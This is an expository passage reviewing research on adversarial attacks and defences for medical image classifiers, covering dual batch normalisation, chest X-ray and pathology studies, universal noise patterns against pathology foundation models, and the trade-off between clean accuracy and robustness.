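Each layer of a neural network turns an image into many numbers, called features. Batch normalisation keeps each feature within a steady range, which makes training more stable. It replaces a feature value $x$ with

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. A finished model may receive one scan at a time, so it uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

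Training on a mix of clean and attacked images can lower robust accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a large network on equal numbers of clean ImageNet photographs and photographs attacked with a budget of 16/255. Its robust accuracy was 20.9% under a PGD attack with 2,000 steps. When they removed the clean images from training, robust accuracy rose to 39.2%. They suggested that clean and attacked images produce features with different averages, so a single set of normalisation averages suits neither.

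To fix this, they gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images (the clean layers) and one for attacked images (the adversarial layers). Both sets shared all the other weights. The network reached 38.3% robust accuracy with the adversarial layers, even though clean images were back in the training data. With the clean layers, it reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the standard network's 78.9%.

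### How Han and colleagues trained their networks

Han and colleagues applied this dual normalisation to ResNet-50. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 images with their correct labels.
2. Alter each image with ten steps of PGD, changing no pixel by more than 0.005 in total.
3. Run the unaltered images through the shared weights and the clean layers, and compute the loss.
4. Run the altered images through the same shared weights and the adversarial layers, and compute the loss.
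5. Add the two losses and update the shared weights and both sets of normalisation layers.

Write $\psi$ for the shared weights, and $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ for the parameters of the two sets of normalisation layers. Training then solves

$$\min_{\psi,\,\phi_{\text{clean}},\,\phi_{\text{adv}}} \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(\psi, \phi_{\text{clean}};\, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\psi, \phi_{\text{adv}};\, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

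The budget of 0.005 is small, about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. It is a quarter of the budget Finlayson and colleagues used against chest X-rays and about a sixth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Han and colleagues explain the benefit by approximating the loss on a slightly altered image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

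The second term depends on how steeply the loss changes around the image, and the third on how sharply it curves ($H$ is the matrix of second derivatives). Adversarial training reduces both terms, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in any direction. But some small differences between scans are useful for diagnosis, and an over-smoothed model misses them. With dual normalisation, the extra terms affect the shared weights and the adversarial layers but not the clean layers, which can still respond to fine detail.

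### The data and the accuracy results

The chest X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. Han and colleagues trained on 191,027 frontal radiographs and tested on 202 scans labelled by three radiologists. For an external test, they used 22,433 radiographs from ChestX-ray8, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The knee dataset had 917 MRI scans, labelled by the state of the anterior cruciate ligament, and the lung dataset had 888 CT scans.

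Ordinary adversarial training, with one set of normalisation layers, significantly lowered AUROC on the MRI and CT data. The loss was smaller on CheXpert, which fits the theory that learning to be robust takes more examples than learning to be accurate. With dual normalisation, Han and colleagues found no significant difference from the standard model on any of the three datasets. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) list the scores in a preprint with the same title:

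| Dataset and finding | Standard model, clean AUROC | Dual normalisation, clean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Knee MRI, healthy ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Knee MRI, partial injury | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Knee MRI, complete rupture | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray, oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| X-ray, consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
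| X-ray, pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| X-ray, pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| X-ray, effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The MRI and CT scores are nearly identical. The descriptions of those datasets suggest that Han and colleagues randomly split individual slices and image patches between training and testing, so parts of one patient's scan may have been in both sets. That would inflate both models' scores, but there is no obvious reason it would close the gap between the models.

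On the X-rays, the average score over the seven findings is 0.871 for the standard model and 0.864 for the dual model, but scores for individual findings differ by up to 0.07 in either direction. Pneumonia is one of the worst affected. At the thresholds the researchers chose, both models caught every pneumonia case, but the false positive rate was 27% for the standard model and 41% for the dual model. Han and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples, since only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumonia.

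None of these differences is statistically significant. Han and colleagues set a strict threshold, a p-value below 0.001, but a looser one would not have changed the result because the p-value for pneumonia is 0.35. However, the test set is small. For pneumothorax, the reported rates match a test set with 7 positive scans and 195 negative ones, in which the standard model found five of the seven cases and the dual model found four, a difference of one patient. The confidence intervals printed beside the scores look far too narrow for so few cases. A test this small can't rule out a loss that would matter in a clinic, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the models are equivalent.

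The external test is better evidence because it has over a hundred times as many scans. The dual model beat the ordinary hardened model there and came close to the standard one, but it was slightly worse on cardiomegaly, oedema and atelectasis. Its largest gain on the 202 CheXpert scans had been on cardiomegaly, so that gain was either chance or specific to CheXpert. Han and colleagues suggest that the external results were weaker because the two collections differ in pixel brightness and because robust learning needs more data to generalise to new images.

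They also retrained the models on 1% and 10% of CheXpert. The dual model's AUROC rose with more data for most findings. For cardiomegaly, oedema and pneumothorax, the ordinary hardened model did about as well with 10% of the images as with all of them, so more data alone didn't close the gap.

### What the radiologists thought of the saliency maps

Han and colleagues also argued for adversarial training on the grounds that it makes a model's decisions easier to interpret. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, in this case by showing the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images from each dataset on a scale from 0 (no connection to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it).

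| Images | Standard model | Ordinary adversarial training | Dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement over the standard model is large, but the absolute ratings are modest. On the rating scale, 2 means a doubtful, moderate connection and 3 means a definite but partial one. The radiologists also differed a lot. Their average ratings for the standard model's X-ray maps ranged from 0.13 to 1.53, and one preferred the standard model's MRI maps to those from ordinary adversarial training.

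Han and colleagues tested whether any training on noisy images would produce clearer maps by training models on X-rays with random noise. One radiologist rated 100 of the resulting maps. The average ratings were 1.14 with weak noise and 1.35 with strong noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training, so the kind of alteration matters. The study did not compare diagnoses made with and without the maps, so whether they improve diagnosis is still an open question, as the researchers acknowledge.

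### Which layers produced each result

A model with dual normalisation can process a scan through either of two sets of layers, and the results depend on which set is used. Han and colleagues don't always specify which.

| Result | Model and layers behind it |
|---|---|
| Clean AUROC close to the standard model's | Dual model, almost certainly through the clean layers |
| Resistance to PGD on chest X-rays | Apparently the ordinary hardened model, which has only one set |
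| Smooth loss around each X-ray | Dual model, through the adversarial layers |
| Higher-rated saliency maps | Dual model, layers not stated |

Han and colleagues do not state that the clean AUROC scores come from the clean layers, but their explanation implies it. They argue that these layers preserve accuracy because they avoid the over-smoothing. A result in the preprint also suggests this, as raising the training budget from 0.005 to 0.04 made little difference to the dual model's performance. Training a model to withstand changes eight times as large would normally lower its accuracy, unless the researchers measured it through layers that do not have to withstand any.

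The robustness evidence comes from an experiment that attacks chest X-rays with increasing strength, but it tests a different model, which uses the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and has only one set of normalisation layers. For the dual model, Han and colleagues show that the loss is smooth around X-rays when the adversarial layers are on. The article's main text and the preprint's tables don't report the dual model's AUROC under attack with either set of layers.

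The saliency ratings raise a similar problem. If the maps came from the adversarial layers and the diagnoses from the clean layers, the maps would explain a calculation the model didn't use for its diagnoses.

Another measurement in the paper suggests that the dual model behaves like two networks. Han and colleagues compared the features in different layers of each model. In the ordinary hardened model, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried nearly the same information, as if the network had become shallower. The dual model showed this pattern when the adversarial layers were on, but looked like a standard network when the clean layers were on.

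### A direct test on CIFAR-10

In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed TRADES, trained ResNet-18 on equal parts clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with an attack budget of 8/255. They then tested the trained network using each set of normalisation layers separately.

| Network | Layers used in the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
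|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of normalisation layers | The only set | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Two sets | Adversarial layers | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Two sets | Clean layers | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

The network is about as accurate through the clean layers as a standard ResNet-18, which scores 94.0%, and about as easy to fool. It is robust through the adversarial layers, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. The dual model's 94.91% clean accuracy and 46.19% robust accuracy come from different layers, so no single classifier achieves both.

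Under PGD, the network with one set of layers seems almost as robust as the adversarial layers, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 7%, which shows that a weak test can overstate robustness. This matters for the X-ray study because one of Han and colleagues' figure captions describes their single-set model as trained on both clean and attacked images. If the same model produced their PGD result, a stronger attack might have removed much of its apparent robustness.

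Doubling the training budget to 16/255 hardly changed clean accuracy with the clean layers, which was 94.2%, but clean accuracy with the adversarial layers fell to 61.8%. Han and colleagues saw the same insensitivity to the training budget on medical images, which supports the view that their AUROC scores came from the clean layers.

### Why one pass through the network need not deliver both properties

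Each run of the network uses either the clean or the adversarial normalisation layers. The shared weights form one classifier with the clean layers and another with the adversarial layers. The first is trained only to classify clean images correctly, with no term in the loss for resisting attacks, and the second is trained only on attacked images. The two can therefore behave differently even though they share most of their weights.

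Xie and Yuille attributed the large effect of separate normalisation to the averages $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but later experiments point to the learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues trained a network in which clean and attacked images shared the same averages but had separate scales and offsets. It behaved much like full dual normalisation, with 94.7% clean accuracy and almost no robustness in one mode, and 81.9% clean accuracy and 44.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in the other. They describe the network as learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, with a few separate parameters for each.

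Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, reached the same conclusion on ImageNet. They used a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them together with an extra list of learned numbers. They gave it one list for clean images and another for attacked images, and shared everything else. The second list added only 768 parameters to about 86 million, less than a thousandth of one percent. The network reached 83.56% clean accuracy with the clean list, nearly a point above standard training, and 49.87% robust accuracy at 4/255 with the attacked list.

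### Choosing the layers requires knowing whether the input was attacked

A hospital that installed such a model would have to decide which layers to use for each scan. Using the clean layers for every scan would keep the accuracy of a standard model, but probably also most of its vulnerability to attack. The adversarial layers would give more protection but be less accurate on clean scans. Which choice leads to fewer mistakes depends on how often attacks happen. To get both benefits, the hospital would have to detect which scans had been attacked and send only those through the adversarial layers.

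This limitation was known before Han and colleagues published. Xie and Yuille had pointed out that nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked, so they reported results for each set of layers separately. A detector could choose which layers to use, but an adaptive attacker could try to fool the detector and the clean layers together.

Rebuffi and colleagues avoid the choice by blending the two modes. They take a weighted average of the two sets of separate parameters and use the result for every image:

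$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

Here $\beta$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the offset in batch normalisation. The blended network needs only one run per image and no detector. It lets the user choose a balance between the accuracy of one mode and the robustness of the other without retraining, but it doesn't keep both in full.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* instead proposes dropping batch normalisation altogether, which leaves only one mode, so there is no need to choose between modes. Rebuffi and colleagues accept that this keeps clean accuracy high, but report that it weakens robustness against stronger attacks.

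### What the CIFAR-10 result means for the X-ray study

The CIFAR-10 experiment is not a replication of Han and colleagues' work on X-rays, because it used tiny colour photographs, a smaller network and a limit on image changes about six times as large. The clean layers of a chest X-ray model might keep some resistance to changes as small as 0.005, but there is little reason to expect it. Han and colleagues' standard X-ray model was easily misled by changes of only 0.002, and clean layers otherwise seem to behave like a standard model.

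Han and colleagues released their code and trained weights, so someone could settle the question fairly easily by running AutoAttack on the dual model through each set of layers and reporting both clean and robust AUROC. The larger external collection would be better for this test, since a handful of positive cases can't reveal a small loss. Until then, their study supports the narrower claim that adding attacked images to the training data, with separate normalisation, need not make a medical model much worse on clean scans, but it doesn't show that the model which keeps its accuracy is protected against attacks.

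### Chest X-ray studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) still describes adversarial training methods as usually reducing performance on clean images. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a classifier that detects many chest diseases at once. They used standard pixel attacks and a new attack that makes more natural-looking changes by redrawing the X-ray with an image generator. The undefended classifier had an AUROC of 0.799 on clean images.

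| Defence | AUROC, one-step attack | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing (slight blurring) | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Adversarial training helped more than blurring or compression, especially when a higher share of the training images were attacked. The protection was still poor, since an AUROC of 0.599 is closer to chance than to the clean score, and the best defence against the image generator barely beat guessing. Pal and colleagues give no clean AUROC for the retrained classifiers, so their results can't show whether this modest gain reduced performance on clean images. They also retrained on a set of adversarial images made in advance,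 which usually protects a model less well than generating new ones throughout training.

Pal and colleagues' attack also shows that robustness is hard to judge when an attacker can do more than adjust pixels slightly, because larger changes may alter the true label. When a clinician compared the images, the diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of those made to fool a single-disease classifier, but for only 73.8% of those made to fool the multi-disease classifier. In about a quarter of the multi-disease cases, the attack may therefore have changed the visible signs of disease, and the classifier's new answer may have been correct. The researchers call for a larger study with several radiologists.

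Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues had already found, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, that assessments of chest X-ray models differ widely with the dataset, the network architecture and the measure of robustness, even with ordinary pixel attacks. The attack used in training also matters. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* describes retraining on images from a one-step attack. Such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD, so a good score against the one-step attack alone would be weak evidence of robustness.

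The most favourable recent result comes from CT. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that adversarial training cut the success rate of one family of attacks to 7% without harming the network's ability to find faint objects in scans of a phantom, a manufactured object used to test scanners. Phantom scans lack the anatomical variety of real patients, so a network may lose less useful detail when training makes it less sensitive to small changes.

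## Pathology slides: adversarial training compared with a change of architecture

The chest X-ray studies kept the same kind of network and changed its training, but pathology researchers have also tried changing the network. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues' *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer design. The transformer was just as accurate on clean slides and much harder to attack, even with no defence, so they recommended transformers for large-scale use in pathology. However, this advantage appeared only against very small changes to the image, and their kidney results favour adversarial training of the older network.

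### Two architectures and two cancers

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and combines the local patterns they detect, such as edges, into larger ones. A vision transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained both to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes from scanned slides of stained tissue. The training slides came from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and the test slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. For a second task, sorting stomach cancers into two subtypes, they trained on slides from only 191 patients and tested on slides from 249 patients in Bern, Switzerland.

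A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the researchers took 100 random tiles from each slide, labeled every tile with the slide's diagnosis, and averaged the model's predictions over the tiles. They trained each model five times and attacked it with white-box PGD at three small budgets. The hardened models were trained adversarially with a budget of 0.0015.

| Kidney cancer, AUROC | Clean | Budget 0.00025 | Budget 0.00075 | Budget 0.0015 |
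|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, standard | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Convolutional network, hardened | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, standard | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, hardened | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Without a defence, the transformer is the better choice. At the largest of these budgets, the convolutional network ranks cases worse than chance, while the transformer ranks most of them correctly. As the budget rises, the p-values for the difference between the two are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, uncorrected for multiple tests.

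Adversarial training changes the ranking. The hardened convolutional network's AUROC is 0.004 lower than the standard transformer's on clean slides and 0.105 higher under the strongest of these attacks. It also scores higher than the hardened transformer in every column. Hardening reduced the convolutional network's clean AUROC by 0.006, which is less than the variation between training runs, and the transformer's by 0.020. At the smallest attack budget, the hardened transformer did worse than the standard one.

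The stomach cancer task was harder, and hardening reduced clean performance more.

| Stomach cancer, AUROC | Clean | Budget 0.00025 | Budget 0.00075 | Budget 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, standard | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Convolutional network, hardened | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Transformer, hardened | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

The standard transformer scored 0.768 on clean slides, so hardening lowered each architecture's score by about 0.03. For the convolutional network, that was nearly five times the loss on the kidney task. A shortage of data may partly explain the larger loss, since the stomach models had about a fifth as many training patients and learning to be robust tends to take more examples. On the stomach task, the hardened transformer was more robust than the hardened convolutional network at the larger budgets but less accurate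 on clean slides.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, who included Han from the chest X-ray study, also tried dual normalisation, which uses separate layers for clean and attacked images. On kidney slides, the dual model's clean AUROC was 0.946, slightly below the 0.954 from ordinary adversarial training, and it gave no extra protection. The difference in clean scores is well within the variation between runs, but the result doesn't support the idea that dual normalisation preserves accuracy better. It is also unclear from the article's main text which set of layers produced each score.

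### How much protection the transformer gives

The researchers also ran six attacks on 450 kidney tiles and counted how often each one changed the model's answer. PGD succeeded on 14.4% of tiles against both standard models, at a budget of 0.00025 against the convolutional network and 0.0015 against the transformer. AutoAttack's success rates were also close, at 13.6% and 13.3% respectively. In this test, the transformer therefore withstood changes about six times as large. These figures don't support the claim in the article's abstract that transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust".

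Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues offer several explanations. The transformer's loss had smaller gradients with respect to the pixels. The transformer also separated the cancer subtypes more widely in its internal features, and the resulting clusters kept more of their structure under attack. Maps of the regions that influenced its answer hardly changed under attack, while the convolutional network's maps spread into irrelevant tissue. The researchers suggest that working with patches makes a transformer less dependent on fine detail such as lines and edges.

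Smaller gradients would explain why the advantage is limited. If an attacker can change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$, the most they can raise the loss is roughly

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

because the best small change moves each value $x_i$ in whichever direction increases the loss. If one network's gradients are a sixth as large as another's, an attacker needs about six times the budget to do the same damage. The approximation holds only for small changes, but it shows how a network can resist a tiny attack without resisting a larger one.

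The other explanations describe what happens inside the network but don't establish the cause. To test whether size or pretraining data explained the transformer's advantage, the researchers attacked BiT, a convolutional network with more parameters and more pretraining data than the ResNet. BiT was no more robust overall, so these two factors alone probably don't explain the advantage. Other differences in how the networks were built and trained could still explain it.

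Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), a different group from the developers of MixedNUTS, had already examined some of those differences in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* They compared a transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size on ImageNet, where both had a clean accuracy of about 77%. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, the transformer's robust accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet's 17.8%. At 4/255, both scored zero.

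They then used adversarial training on both the transformer and the older ResNet design. The transformer reached 35.5% robust accuracy, compared with 26.4% for the ResNet. A small change to the ResNet closed this gap. When they replaced its activation function (the simple formula applied to each internal value) with the smoother one that transformers use, its robust accuracy also rose to 35.5%. Its clean accuracy was 67.4%, slightly above the transformer's 66.5%.

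Other comparisons of the two architectures have had mixed results. *RobustART* (2021) reports that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial changes, even when the training settings match, but less robust to natural noise. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a study of skin disease images, an undefended transformer did worse under attack than two convolutional networks. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy on attacked images from 27.6% to 90.0%. The benefit of a transformer seems to depend on the task, the training and the attack, so a hospital can't assume that its own transformer will be more robust.

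### Does adversarial training require knowing the attack?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues prefer transformers partly because they think adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the attack. Their results only partly support this view. They trained the convolutional network to resist PGD, and it also resisted the other attacks that change pixels within a budget. At a budget of 0.0015, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 48.7% to 6.9%, and the success rate of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fell from 24.0% to 2.0%.

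The exception was AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. Its success rate against the convolutional network was 56% to 69% before hardening and 69% to 76% afterwards. Hardening can therefore fail against a kind of change that training did not include, or even make the network more vulnerable to it. AdvDrop also succeeded on 45% to 62% of tiles against the standard transformer, so changing the architecture didn't solve this problem either.

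### One noise pattern against many models

Since 2022, many pathology systems have come to rely on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of slides, usually without diagnostic labels. Developers use it to turn each tile into a list of features, then train a small classifier on those features for each task. Most of these models are vision transformers, so the field has largely adopted the recommended architecture.

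Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, tested seven pathology foundation models with a single noise pattern. They developed the pattern using one model, UNI2-h, and added it unchanged to images they hadn't used to make it. For the other models, this was a transfer attack, meaning that the pattern had been developed on a different model. They also tested two convolutional networks designed for pathology, KimiaNet and CSCO.

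| Model | Architecture | Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Transformer | Colorectal tissue | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Transformer | Colorectal tissue | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-Gigapath | Transformer | Colorectal tissue | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Convolutional | Lung and colon tissue | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO | Convolutional | Lung and colon tissue | 83.1% | 20.0% |

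The colorectal task has nine tissue types, so UNI2-h's accuracy was close to random guessing. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on any of the foundation models, which means the damage came from the pattern's structure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern exploits features the models share. At high contrast, it shows dark specks that resemble cell nuclei, which every pathology model must learn to recognise.

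The effect on whole slides was smaller. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a system that answers questions about an entire slide, with a pattern prepared on the model it uses to read tiles. SlideChat's average accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. On the important question of whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, it fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Combining many tiles therefore didn't remove the attack's effect, but a large loss of accuracy on tiles need not mean an equally large loss on slides.

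### Are the two studies compatible?

The two studies used very different budgets. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 brightness steps out of 255. The table converts this to a scale from 0 to 1, assuming Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used that scale, as is usual.

| Change | Scale from 0 to 1 | Brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest budget in 2022 | 0.00025 | 0.06 |
| Largest of the three small budgets in 2022 | 0.0015 | 0.38 |
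| Noise pattern in 2026 | 0.078 | 20 |
| Very large budget in 2022 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| Detection threshold, noise made for the transformer | 0.13 | 33 |
| Detection threshold, noise made for the convolutional network | 0.19 | 48 |

The 2026 budget is about 52 times the one at which the standard transformer still had an AUROC of 0.827, and a sixfold advantage would not be enough to withstand that increase. The small budgets are also impractical for attacks through saved files, because an ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps. Saving a tile after a change of at most 0.38 steps would round every pixel back to its original value. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values inside the software after it had opened the file, whereas the 2026 pattern can survive in a saved image.

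Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested a budget of 0.1, at which every model failed, hardened or not. AutoAttack changed the answer on 54.9% of tiles for the standard convolutional network and 55.8% for the standard transformer. These are probably total failures, since Square Attack produced exactly the same two percentages, which suggests that they are the maximum possible. Both attacks normally skip images that the model already gets wrong, so about 55% may be the share of tiles that each model classified correctly before the attack.

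The 2022 and 2026 results do not directly contradict each other, because the 2022 transformer resisted tiny changes but failed at a perturbation budget slightly above the one used in 2026. Its results therefore never implied that a transformer would withstand the noise pattern.

But newer pathology transformers also fail at tiny budgets, so budget size doesn't explain everything. In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) attacked 23 foundation models with five-step PGD on 12 classification datasets. They measured the F1-score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. At a budget of 0.0015, the pathology models trained only on images lost 34 to 58 points from clean scores of roughly 77 to 84. UNI2-h and Virchow2, both transformers, each lost 34 points.

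The attacks in THUNDER were even smaller than their nominal budget of 0.0015, because Marza and colleagues applied it after normalisation. Normalisation usually stretches pixel values by a factor of four or five, so the budget corresponds to about 0.0003 on the scale from 0 to 1. Developers also trained the models in THUNDER differently from those of 2022, and some of the tasks have many more classes. Either difference could make the models easier to attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) had already reported that pretraining on larger datasets doesn't improve adversarial robustness unless it includes adversarial training.

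The resistance that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured is specific to their transformer and tasks, so relying on architecture as a general defence would be a mistake.

### Can a pathologist see the change?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured two thresholds at which people notice an attack, 0.13 and 0.19. By these measurements, a doctor would often miss an attack of strength 0.1, which defeats every model they tested. They considered attacks of that strength less relevant in practice because they placed the threshold of human perception at 0.1, lower than either measured value.

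The thresholds are uncertain. One doctor looked at three tiles, each attacked at 50 strengths, and judged whether noise was visible. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. This test can't show how much pathologists differ, or whether they would notice noise during routine work, when nobody has asked them to look for it. The thresholds also depend on the conversion to brightness steps. If the 2022 budgets applied to normalised values, as in THUNDER, the thresholds would be only about 7 to 11 steps, and the 2026 pattern would exceed them.

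Wang and colleagues describe their attacked colorectal images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but mention clear visual changes in images from another dataset. They didn't measure how much noise it takes for a person to notice it. A pathologist who doesn't notice the noise can still read the tissue correctly and reject the model's answer, so human review remains useful against this attack if the pathologist makes an independent diagnosis.

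### The defences tested in 2026

Wang and colleagues first tried a low-pass filter, which blurs fine detail, to remove the pattern before the image reaches the model. The filter largely restored accuracy against the original attack, but it blurred the tissue so much that they considered the images clinically unacceptable. The classifiers still worked on these images, which suggests that telling nine broad tissue types apart requires little fine detail, but other diagnoses may depend on it. An adaptive attack, prepared with the filter in place, again greatly reduced the accuracy of all seven models.

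The second defence, robustness tokens, adds a few learned inputs to a transformer to stabilise its features. It didn't work, though it barely changed clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean, without tokens | Clean, with tokens | Attacked, without tokens | Attacked, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% | 97.3% | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Prov-Gigapath | 96.4% | 97.2% | 48.7% | 10.0% |

Prov-Gigapath failed partially under attack without the defence and almost completely with it. The defence also lowered the accuracy under attack of a third model, Virchow, from 24.5% to 19.9%. A hospital that checked only accuracy on clean images would not have noticed the problem.

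Detection gave the best results. A small network trained to recognise the attack caught 99.7% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. A larger network caught 99.8% and wrongly flagged 0.5%. With the small network, a slide with 1,000 clean tiles would produce about 13 false alarms, so a practical system would have to judge a slide by the share of tiles flagged. Wang and colleagues propose that staff rescan the glass slide after an alarm. If the new scan is clean, somebody probably altered the stored file. Wang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the detector, so its performance against one is unknown.

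Wang and colleagues suggest adversarial training with their noise patterns as a further defence, but did not test it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made ten foundation models more robust to differences between scanners and stains, with no observed loss of performance. But those differences arise by accident, and robustness to them doesn't imply robustness to changes an attacker chooses to do the most damage.

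### Adversarial training at a larger budget

The small loss of accuracy on kidney slides may be due in large part to the tiny perturbation budget used in training. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, used a budget of 8/255, about 21 times that of the kidney study. They trained a ResNet-50 on microscope images of brain tumours from 243 patients and tested it on images from 60 others. Their method teaches the network to give similar features to images from the same patient, even when an attack is designed to make those features differ.

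| ResNet-50, brain tumours | Standard, clean | Hardened, clean | Standard, PGD at 8/255 | Hardened, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per tile | 83.1% | 66.4% | 5.5% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy per slide | 89.1% | 76.3% | 3.1% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy per patient | 90.0% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 76.7% |

The hardened network lost 17 percentage points of clean accuracy on tiles and 13 on patients. The patient-level loss means eight more wrong diagnoses among the 60 test patients, even without an attack. The protection is large, but Malik and colleagues tested it with ten-step attacks rather than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy figures may be too high. Clean accuracy also depends on the training method, and a simpler version that didn't use information about which tiles came from the same patient reached only 44.8% on tiles.

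The budget can't account for the whole difference in clean performance, because the task, training method and accuracy measure also differ from those in the kidney study. But 8/255 is less than half the size of the 2026 noise pattern, and hardening a model against that pattern could reduce clean accuracy far more than the 0.006 AUROC loss on kidney slides suggests.

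## Small biomedical image datasets: does accurate diagnosis depend on fragile features?

Hardening lowered the brain tumour network's clean accuracy by 17 points but barely affected the kidney network's. Such losses may occur because standard models rely on faint patterns that hardened models learn to ignore. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested this idea on five sets of small medical images. They found that these fragile patterns do predict diagnoses, and that hardened networks lost 2 to 12 points of clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues, however, conclude from their own experiments that adversarial training can make some medical models more robust without reducing clean accuracy, especially with a small training budget.

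### Non-robust features

The idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have an average of zero. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label:

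$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this relationship without exceeding the budget:

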